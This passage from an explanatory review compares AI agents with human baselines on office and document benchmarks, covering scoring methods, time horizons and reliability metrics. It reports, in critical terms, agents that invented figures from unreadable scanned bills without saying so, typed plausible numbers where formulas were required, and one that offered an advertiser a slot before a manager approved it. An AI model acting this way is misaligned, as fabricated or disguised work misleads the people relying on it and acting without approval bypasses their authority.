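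Strong agents recovered from failed searches more often than weak ones. When the first query missed the right document, people, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found it later more than 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 56% of the time and GPT-4.1 Nano 12%. Borchmann and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of a query changed from one search to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.38 and GPT-4.1 Nano 0.10. Agents that changed their queries more tended to score higher.

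The number of searches alone is a poor measure of skill. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the weakest agent searched the most, and agents that searched more tended to be less accurate. In *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the systems with larger search budgets instead did best. *SciExplore* also found that human experts tend to narrow a search with filters and specific names, while agents often guess the answer and then search to confirm it. Guessing first would add searches, but it isn't necessarily a bad strategy.

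Extra searches are also cheap. In their conference talk *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent at $45, or 9 cents a question. At the $30 an hour that GAIA's makers assumed, 3.3 minutes of a person's time costs $1.65, so an employer would have little reason to object to nine searches.

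Cost becomes a problem when nothing limits the search. In another setup, the same Claude model wrote code to work through the entire collection and called further models to read parts of it. This setup processed more than 270 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), cost about $850 and scored 70.5%, ten points below the cheaper agent.

### The Kuiper statistic

Borchmann and colleagues wanted a single number for whether a solver's effort pays off. They chose the Kuiper statistic, which measures how much accuracy changes as effort rises. To calculate it, sort the N questions from least to most effort, using the number of steps. Let yⱼ be 1 if the solver got the j-th question in that order right and 0 if not, and let ȳ be the solver's overall accuracy. Then keep a running total of how far the solver is ahead of or behind its own average:

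D₀ = 0, Dₖ = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₖ − ȳ)

The Kuiper statistic K is the highest value of D minus the lowest. Suppose two agents each get three of five questions right, so ȳ is 0.6. Each right answer adds 0.4 to the running total, and each wrong one subtracts 0.6.

| Searches used | Agent A | A's running total | Agent B | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.4 | right | 0.4 |
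| 2 | right | 0.8 | wrong | −0.2 |
| 3 | right | 1.2 | right | 0.2 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | wrong | −0.4 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.0 | right | 0.0 |

K is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 for agent A and 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 for agent B. All of A's long searches failed, while B was about as likely to succeed after a long search as after a short one.

On MADQA, people had a K of 14.6. The agents ranged from 22.9 (Gemini 3 Pro in the setup that works through the collection with code) to 73.2 (GPT-5 Mini). The Gemini agent that tied with people had 25.8. GPT-5 had 52.6, although its accuracy was only 4.5 points lower than Gemini's. Borchmann and colleagues conclude that people are better at matching their effort to their chances of success.

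K is measured in questions, so it grows with the size of the test. Its largest possible value is N × ȳ × (1 − ȳ), reached when all the right answers come before all the wrong ones, as with agent A. K is 20% of the maximum for people, 35% for the tied Gemini agent and 66% for GPT-5 Mini, with each maximum calculated from their own accuracy.

K is also above zero when effort and accuracy are unrelated, because right and wrong answers never alternate perfectly. With 500 questions and 82% accuracy, chance alone would produce a K of about 11 on average and more than 15 about one time in 20. People's K of 14.6 is therefore consistent with no relationship between effort and accuracy, but Gemini's 25.8 is too high for that.

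An agent can have a high K without wasting effort. One that rushed its easy questions and got them wrong, then searched patiently and got the rest right, would have the same K as agent A. GPT-4.1 Nano has a low K of 28.6, close to Gemini's, but got only 19.5% of the questions right. Borchmann and colleagues acknowledge that a low K can come from uniform behavior as well as from good judgment, and recommend reading K together with accuracy.

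Even a sensible solver will do worse on the questions that take longest, because those tend to be the hardest. People were right 86% of the time when they answered in under a minute and 68% of the time when they took more than ten minutes. A more direct measure of waste would be the share of all searches made on questions the solver got wrong, which could be calculated from the same logs.

Another weakness of K is that many questions take the same number of steps, and the paper's definition doesn't specify how to order them. If agents A and B had used three searches on every question, their effort would have been uninformative, but K could still be 1.2 or 0.8 depending on the order of the rows. This could affect people's score, since they answered so many questions after one query. Treating all questions with the same step count as one group would remove the problem.

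The choice of effort measure matters less for the main comparison. Borchmann and colleagues recalculated K for six agents using tokens instead of steps, and for some of them using time. The values varied, from 21.1 to 31.2 for one GPT-5.2 agent, but none fell below 20. People's K was 14.6 by steps and 12.5 by time. The finding that people's accuracy depends less on effort than agents' accuracy does is therefore fairly solid, but it is weaker evidence that people plan better.

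### Reserved questions and revised answers

The MADQA team ran 16 models on all 2,250 of the benchmark's questions and used the results, rather than random sampling, to choose 500 for the test set. They reserved 100 places for questions that almost none of the models could answer, so that the benchmark would stay useful as models improved. They filled the other 400 with the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones at each level of difficulty.

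Reserving questions because models fail them lowers agents' scores more than people's, as difficulty filtering does. On a random sample of MADQA's questions, the agents would probably have done better relative to people and might have beaten them instead of tying.

The effect may be smaller than the number of reserved questions suggests. Borchmann and colleagues describe these as questions that no current model can solve, but Gemini missed only 87 questions in the final test, so it must have solved at least 13 of the 100. The whole test had only 42 questions that fewer than 10% of the solvers got right. This is probably because the team chose the reserved questions with a stricter scoring method, which compares the text of an answer with the gold answer. When people reviewed answers that this method had scored zero, they found 35% were correct.

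The team also changed some gold answers after testing. They reviewed the questions that every tested model and person had got wrong, replaced fewer than 1% of the answers, mostly because of typos, and added acceptable alternatives to fewer than 5%. This is a sensible way to fix questions that nobody could have got right, but it misses any wrong gold answer that even one weak model happened to match.

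Agents had a small advantage from memory, because the documents are public and models probably saw some of them in training. Without any documents, models answered 9% to 15% of the questions correctly. About 3 points of that came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and the rest came from memory. GPT-5, for example, gave the correct year in which a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened, which most people would have had to look up.

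### Newer agents

The strongest agents in the comparison used models from 2025, and the conference talk in July 2026 showed the same results table. In August, Navarro (2026) announced in *How Progress Agentic RAG Reached #1 on the Snowflake MADQA Leaderboard* that a product from the software company Progress had taken first place. The announcement doesn't include a score, so it doesn't show whether the product outperforms people or by how much. Since the best 2025 agent had already matched people, current ones have very likely passed 82.2%.

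Newer agents can also practice on the benchmark, which its human participants may not have done. The *MADQA* page from Oxford's Reasoning with Machines Lab offers 1,550 training questions with answers, all about the same 800 documents as the test. The test answers remain hidden. *DocPilot* trained a small model partly on MADQA questions, then used the benchmark to compare systems built on GPT-5.4. An agent trained this way has learned which kinds of documents are in the collection and how the questions are worded. A fair human comparison would give people the same practice.

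A new agent could get a higher average than earlier agents by solving the 54 questions that only people got right, or just by not missing questions that other agents already solved. Snowflake could tell which by comparing the new agent's answers with the existing human answers, question by question, without testing anyone again.

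## Comparing finished documents with professional work

Question-by-question comparisons like the one on MADQA need questions with right answers. Much office work produces a deliverable, such as a report, workbook or slide deck, that someone judges as a whole. Two accountants can turn the same receipts into different but equally good budgets, so neither can serve as a gold answer. For such tasks, the human baseline is a deliverable made by a person. Researchers can ask experts whether the person's deliverable is better than the agent's without telling them who made each, or they can score both against the same criteria.

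### Blind comparison by expert judges

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses blind comparison. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, to create the tasks. Each professional wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files needed and supplied a deliverable. Other professionals then reviewed the tasks, usually several times. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the example of an accounting task about the profit and loss of a fall music tour.

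The published comparisons cover 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average. A model gets the request and the files and produces a deliverable. Another professional from the same occupation then gets the same request and files, ranks the unlabeled deliverables, with ties allowed, and explains the ranking. Each model did every task three times, and three judges compared each result with the human deliverable, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

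Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. That is just under half, though Patwardhan's team describes it as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks". The margin of error is between 2 and 7 points, depending on how closely the nine comparisons for a task agree. In updated results, several models passed 50%, and the top one reached roughly 74%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

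The professional had an advantage in these comparisons because the same person wrote both the request and the deliverable, while the model had only the written request. A second professional given only that request would probably lose to the first more often than not. Including the second professional's work in the same blind comparison would show how much of the models' deficit comes from not having written the task.

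The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A judge who recognized a model's work might have rated it lower or higher as a result.

Appearance clearly affected the results. Claude had a higher overall score than GPT-5 because it did best on formatting and slide layout, although GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. Those file types come from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole difference. But when Patwardhan's team gave GPT-5 a long prompt mostly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five points. A client would also care about layout,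 though probably less than about calculation errors.

Judges often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement by scoring a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the difference between two judges' scores from 1. Agreement averaged 71%. Two judges marking at random, with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, would average 52%.

When two judges agree 71% of the time, their errors pull scores toward 50%, making weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better, there are no ties and judges make independent mistakes. To agree 71% of the time, each judge must be right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). A model whose work was worse every time would then still win about 18% of its comparisons. Some disagreements are surely differences of taste, though, and more careful judging would not remove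 those.

AI judges are much cheaper, but they make errors too. OpenAI's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with human judges 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often when grading work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own work. *Joules-to-GDP*, which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks. Gemini's verdicts matched those of two other AI judges on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The judges are fairly consistent with one another, but they could share a preference that experts don't have.

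### Why 50% wins and ties is not parity

Suppose judges prefer a model's work in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50, and call the other 20 ties. The model's rate of wins and ties is 50%, even though judges preferred the professional's work more often.

At parity, each side wins equally often. If t is the share of ties, each side wins (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, so the rate of wins and ties at parity is

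(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

A model that is as good as the professionals would win or tie 50% of comparisons if there were no ties, 60% if 20% were ties, and 70% if 40% were ties. Counting only wins lowers its score instead, to 40% when 20% of comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win keeps its score at 50% however many ties there are.

Claude's 47.6% was below parity regardless of how many comparisons were ties, because the professionals won the other 52.4%. The score of roughly 74% is above parity unless 48% or more of the comparisons were ties, which would be a very high share. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the public GDPval leaderboard gives both the win rate and the combined rate of wins and ties. The difference between the two is the share of ties.

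*Joules-to-GDP* counts a tie as a full success and credits the model with the task's dollar value. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, since a client who can't choose between two reports could use either one. The resulting success rate therefore measures how often the model's work is judged at least as good as a professional's, not how often it is judged better.

### Serious errors behind a good average

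A win rate measures how often judges preferred the model's work, but not how bad the work was when they didn't. In 100 comparisons, one model could win 60 through better layout but give dangerous advice in five of the 40 it loses. Another could win 55 and lose the rest because it left out a helpful chart. Most employers would choose the second model despite its lower win rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

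GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. Catastrophic losses therefore made up at most about 2% of all its deliverables (0.61 × 0.03). The experts rated only the losses, so the total rate of catastrophic work is unknown. A deliverable can win on clarity and still contain a catastrophic mistake that the judge didn't notice. The experts also didn't rate the professionals' deliverables this way, so we don't know whether people make such mistakes more or less often.

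Even a 2% rate of catastrophic mistakes could outweigh the value of the work. The 220 tasks are worth $398 each on average. If a catastrophic mistake cost a company $50,000, a 2% rate would cost it $1,000 per task on average. Rating the severity of mistakes in every deliverable, including the winning ones and the professionals' own, would allow comparison of the risks as well as average performance.

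### Scoring both sides against one list of criteria

Criterion scoring uses a list of things the finished work must contain and mistakes it must avoid. A person or a program checks each deliverable against the list and adds up the points. This shows where each side lost credit, which a simple preference can't do, but it gives no credit for good work that isn't on the list.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Baidu, applied this method to 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a paper, calculating payroll or turning a list of choir members into a spreadsheet. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts narrowed them down to ones that were realistic, long and clear enough to mark. The team then wrote about 22 checks per task and turned them into code.

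If a file fails any usability check, for example because it won't open or the user can't edit it, the whole task scores zero. Otherwise the worker earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each completed requirement, depending on its difficulty, and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each piece of damage, such as a broken layout. If the requirements are worth 20 points in total, a worker who earns 14 and loses 4 for damage scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. The score for a task can't fall below zero.

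Twenty annotators did the tasks without help from language models. At least two worked on each task, and a third joined when one of the first two took more than 1.3 times as long as the other. Zhou and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring human submission for each task and called the result a "best junior-worker reference level". They compared it with five models, all from Chinese developers.

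The benchmark also weights tasks by how long they take people and by their estimated market price. The published weighted scores are in hours and dollars. People earned credit for 54.45 of the 232.4 hours of work across all 100 tasks, and for $144.61 of the $685.60 in task value. The percentages below are these scores divided by the totals.

| Solver | Score | Weighted by time | Weighted by price | Hours per task |
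|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, best submission | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 2.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 0.18 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% | 2.28 |

People led the best model by about 10 points on the unweighted score, 8 points with time weights and 6 points with price weights. The weights also change which model comes first. GLM-5.2 had the highest unweighted score, but Qwen did better on the longer and more expensive tasks.

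The weighted scores are based on the assumption that a partly finished deliverable is worth part of its price. That may be true of a slide deck that needs two more slides, but a payroll sheet with 60% of the salaries right may be worth nothing, because someone has to check every line. The prices are also rough, since about 80% of them are experts' estimates.

Choosing the best human submission favors people when the agent gets only one run. The human row also mixes different people's results. Its score comes from the best submission for each task, but its time is the average of the two fastest accepted submissions, so the person who did the best work may have taken much longer than that time.

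The human score of 27.8% is surprisingly low. On 29% of the tasks, even the best submission scored zero, although a senior expert had checked every submission and sent back any that fell short. So the expert must often have accepted files that the grading code scored zero. Zhou and colleagues say that the expert couldn't check every detail. The code could also be wrong, since the team calibrated it on files that AI agents had made. A person who builds a table by hand in Excel may store it in a way the code wasn't written to handle. Having experts mark a sample of the human files that scored zero would show which explanation is right.

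People therefore did better than these five models under these rules, but the size of their lead is uncertain. The study tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show whether the strongest agents also did worse than people.

### A low score with no human figure

GLM-5.2 scores 17.9% on OmegaUse-OfficeVal and appears to do about two-thirds as well as the best of two or three junior workers. Without the human baseline, its score would look like near-total failure.

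*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, reports no human score, so its results can't be compared with professional work. It contains 70 requests from professionals about complete workbooks and data files. An agent has up to an hour to study the file, and an AI judge marks its written answer against about 11 criteria. The answer passes only if it meets all of them. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%.

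One task is to find the codes in a medical data dictionary that identify patients who have not left home in over four weeks or who have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra listed the right codes for arthritis but only three of the eight for housebound patients. It failed because it left out the other five and didn't mention that one of the forms has no field for arthritis, though a busy colleague might easily have given the same answer.

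Requiring a document to meet every criterion turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in pass rate. Someone with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass 40% of attempts (0.92¹¹), close to Gemini's score. At 95% per criterion the pass rate would be 57%, and at 90% it would be 31%. A professional who was slightly less thorough than Gemini would therefore score well below it.

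There are reasons to expect people to do better than that. The tasks come from workflows in which AI models had failed, which lowers models' scores much as difficulty filtering does. Some evidence is also easier for a person to see, such as a cabinet number that appears only in a diagram pasted into a worksheet. But the files contain up to 300,000 filled cells, and finding every matching row is tedious. In the Office Comprehension Benchmark, people reading Excel files once got 45.9%, even with partial credit.

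Professionals might therefore score far above the model's 38.3%, about the same or far below it. The score does show that a user who needs complete answers to requests like these can't yet rely on a single attempt by the model. Giving each task to one professional who hadn't written it, with the same one-hour limit, would take at most 70 hours. Garre and colleagues exclude attempts that run past the hour instead of counting them as failures, so the comparison would need to treat late attempts the same way for the professionals and the model.

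### Human working time as a scale

Another way to use people as a reference is to time them on tasks and then find the longest tasks an agent can do. The method comes from software work. METR, an organization that tests AI systems' abilities, uses it to calculate a "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

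Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST has 97 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each, and the remaining 66 tasks take a few seconds. The team ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

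p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. In 2025 it was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

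The result depends on which human attempts set the task times. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded, but an appendix gives the same 286 successes for HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts. For HCAST tasks, the team took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. They estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no timed human attempt. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours, regardless of how the attempts went.

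Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and two others give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. If the other two would have needed 12 hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be about four hours. A model that solves the task is credited with two hours of work instead of four, so its time horizon is underestimated. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

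There were still good reasons to exclude failed attempts. Some people lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for no clear reason. The pay scheme also rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task where they could earn more, so the time until they quit would have depended more on the pay scheme than on the task.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon is best read as a comparison with skilled people who are new to the material. Familiarity probably affects document tasks in the same way. An accountant who updates a workbook every month knows which sheet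 is out of date, while a newcomer has to work it out.

Document benchmarks measure human time less consistently, so an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. GDPval uses the professionals' own estimates, which other professionals checked. OmegaUse-OfficeVal averages the two fastest accepted submissions and pays a bonus for speed, so its times are probably shorter than a typical worker's. OfficeQA's half hour per question comes from people who got only about a third of the answers right, so it understates the time a correct answer takes. Models did worse on longer tasks in both GDPval and OmegaUse-OfficeVal, which suggests that human time is a useful measure of difficulty for document tasks too.

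### What speed is worth after checking

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task. ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands each did every task. A program checked each piece of work at several stages.

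On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a freelancer. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. The agents' models are now well over a year old, so that difference may have shrunk.

Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the numbers on scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it looked for other copies online. An expert glancing at the spreadsheet with the invented numbers might see nothing wrong, but a grader using a list of criteria with the correct totals would catch the problem immediately. A blind comparison with a person's spreadsheet might also reveal it, because the numbers would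 differ.

The human freelancers in this study could use any tools, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved AI. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the results. The slower group may also have been less skilled to begin with, so AI was not necessarily the cause.

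The time spent checking an agent's work can use up most of what its speed saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the effect for an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the review takes R, the expert would need H minutes alone and a share w of the model's results are usable, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

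On GDPval's 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it 90 times as fast as the expert, and its win rate against the experts' work was 39%. If an expert reviews every GPT-5 output and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than without any model.

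This calculation is probably too pessimistic about the model in one way, because work judged worse than a professional's may still be usable or need only a small repair. It is too optimistic in another, because it assumes the reviewer catches every bad result and ignores the damage from a catastrophic mistake. At these review times, a model that takes only a few minutes starts to save time once about 28% of its work is usable. A faster model would barely help, since the review alone takes nearly two hours.

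## What an accuracy gap says about reliability

The amount of checking an agent's work needs depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving any task, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%. Both have a single-run accuracy of 80%, so if people also score 80%, the gap is zero for both agents, even though an office would find them very different to work with.

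Running every task several times tells them apart. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in every one of k attempts. If an agent solved a task in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With four successes in five runs, pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include a success, and pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed success rate looks simpler but gives too high a figure. With five runs per task, it would put the variable agent's pass^3 at 58.5% on average, when the true value is 51.2%.

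| | Variable agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% |
| pass^10 | 10.7% | 80% |
| Gap to people who score 80% | 0 points | 0 points |

After some testing, an office could learn which tasks the steady agent fails, perhaps the ones with scanned pages, and give those to a person. That wouldn't work with the variable agent, which might fail tomorrow on a task it solved today.

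### What else reliability includes

Reliability involves more than getting the same result twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 τ-bench tasks that simulate airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

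Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. For success and failure, the team measured it as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the variable agent 0.36. All 15 models had only modest scores, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.

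The formula partly explains that last result. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, and if it improves to solving a task half the time, its score on that task drops to 0. Consistency therefore has to be read together with accuracy, and pass^k reflects both.

Agents can also reach the same answer by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs they gave them. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both could be right. In Yagubyan's tests, agents were correct 90.2% of the time when their sequence of tools was stable and 61.2% when it wasn't, while variation in the inputs made no detectable difference. An unusual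 sequence of steps might therefore be a warning sign, although easy tasks could also produce stable sequences and correct answers.

An agent is robust if small changes in the request or the surroundings don't affect its results. One analyst might ask for "advertising as a share of revenue" and another for "the percentage of sales spent on ads", and both should get 5%. The team divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but many lost accuracy when the wording changed.

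An agent is predictable if people can tell which of its results are wrong. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average, which researchers call good calibration, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide what to check. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% confidence in its correct answers and 30% in its wrong ones is far more useful. The ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones is called discrimination. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

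Safety, in the narrow sense the team uses, is about how much harm an agent does when it breaks a rule. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent with minor violations on 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one with severe violations on 2%, though few employers would consider them equal. The team left safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were minor or moderate. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

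Across 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The flaw in the consistency formula can't explain much of this, because that formula makes up only a ninth of the overall score. But the team used only one harness per benchmark, and 26 customer service tasks are a small sample.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent's failures are easy or very hard to manage, and both are possible between 80% and 100%. One could object that reliability will improve on its own as accuracy rises, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect.

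### Repeated runs of office work

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday in an organization, with mail, chat, a calendar, files and coworkers played by language models. The 100 tasks are mostly everyday work, such as updating a schedule and telling people about it. They are difficult because the agent must know whose approval it needs, what to keep confidential and what not to promise. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check, and each agent did each task three times. The table shows the five models with the highest single-run scores, each at its highest tested effort.

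| Agent | Single run | At least once in three | Every time in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |

Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 are real agents that resemble the two imaginary ones. Their single-run scores differ by three points, so they would look almost the same when compared with a human baseline. But Astra 6 succeeded in every run on 40% of the tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so on only 24%.

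If Astra 6.2 had an equal chance of solving every task, its 68.2% accuracy would give a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 32%. Its actual scores of 84.0% and 50.0% show it is steady on many tasks and variable on others. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 32 on some runs but not all. On 16 of those 32, a failing run did something the task required the agent not to do.

In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a show that has an advertiser. Astra 6.2 did everything correctly on one of three runs, so pass@3 counts the task as solved. On the other two runs, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It later tried to withdraw one of those offers, but the advertiser had already received the email.

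These scores may be slightly too high because a language model graded the runs. When human reviewers checked 73 earlier runs that it had passed, they agreed after discussion that eight should have failed. The choice of tasks lowers the scores, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four chosen models had failed at least once.

Agents have improved quickly at this work. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 10% of the tasks on every run, compared with 50% for Astra 6.2 in November. The share solved on only some runs rose from 22% to 34%. Many tasks therefore went from never being solved to being solved sometimes, which raises average accuracy without making the agent dependable on them. This trend is more hopeful than the nearly flat one on GAIA, but the two results don't conflict, because pass^3 rises with accuracy even if consistency stays the same.

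Agents that operate a computer through its screen show the same pattern over more runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% on some runs but not others. They note that modern agents already beat the human baseline on OSWorld. That baseline is an average, so it can't show how much an agent's results vary between runs.

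Randomness in how a model chooses its words is part of the problem, but removing it didn't make agents dependable. Without it, the share of tasks solved on all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA, a small model, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Harmless changes to the screen's appearance reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success helped more, raising pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague requests that an agent interprets differently each time. The team could see the scoring program when rewriting the tasks, though, so the gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would get.

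### Short edits and whole workflows

An agent that is dependable on small jobs may fail when those jobs are parts of a larger one. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks have four levels: one edit, several edits to one file, a whole workflow in one file, and a workflow across several files. A program opens the finished file and checks that the agent made the requested changes and didn't damage anything else.

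GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but 23.7% of the workflows across several files. These are averages over several harnesses, including a restrictive one in which the model passed 13.8% of all tasks. Even in its best setup, where it passed 67.1% of all tasks, its success rate fell sharply on workflows.

Small error rates add up over many steps, as with the copied figures in OfficeQA. But Jiang and colleagues argue that the number of steps matters less than how closely the parts of a file depend on one another. Averaged over all agents, the pass rate in Excel fell from 43.3% for several edits to one file to 5.8% for whole workflows, while in PDFs it fell from 38.6% to 23.3%. Moving a row in a workbook can break a total on another sheet, while the pages of a PDF are mostly separate. With only 15 workflows per format, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Excel and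 PDFs is large.

Many of the failed files also looked right. Agents typed a plausible number where the task required a formula, or made a PowerPoint table look correct without properly updating the real one. A colleague who opened the workbook might not notice the typed number until someone changed an input and the total stayed the same.

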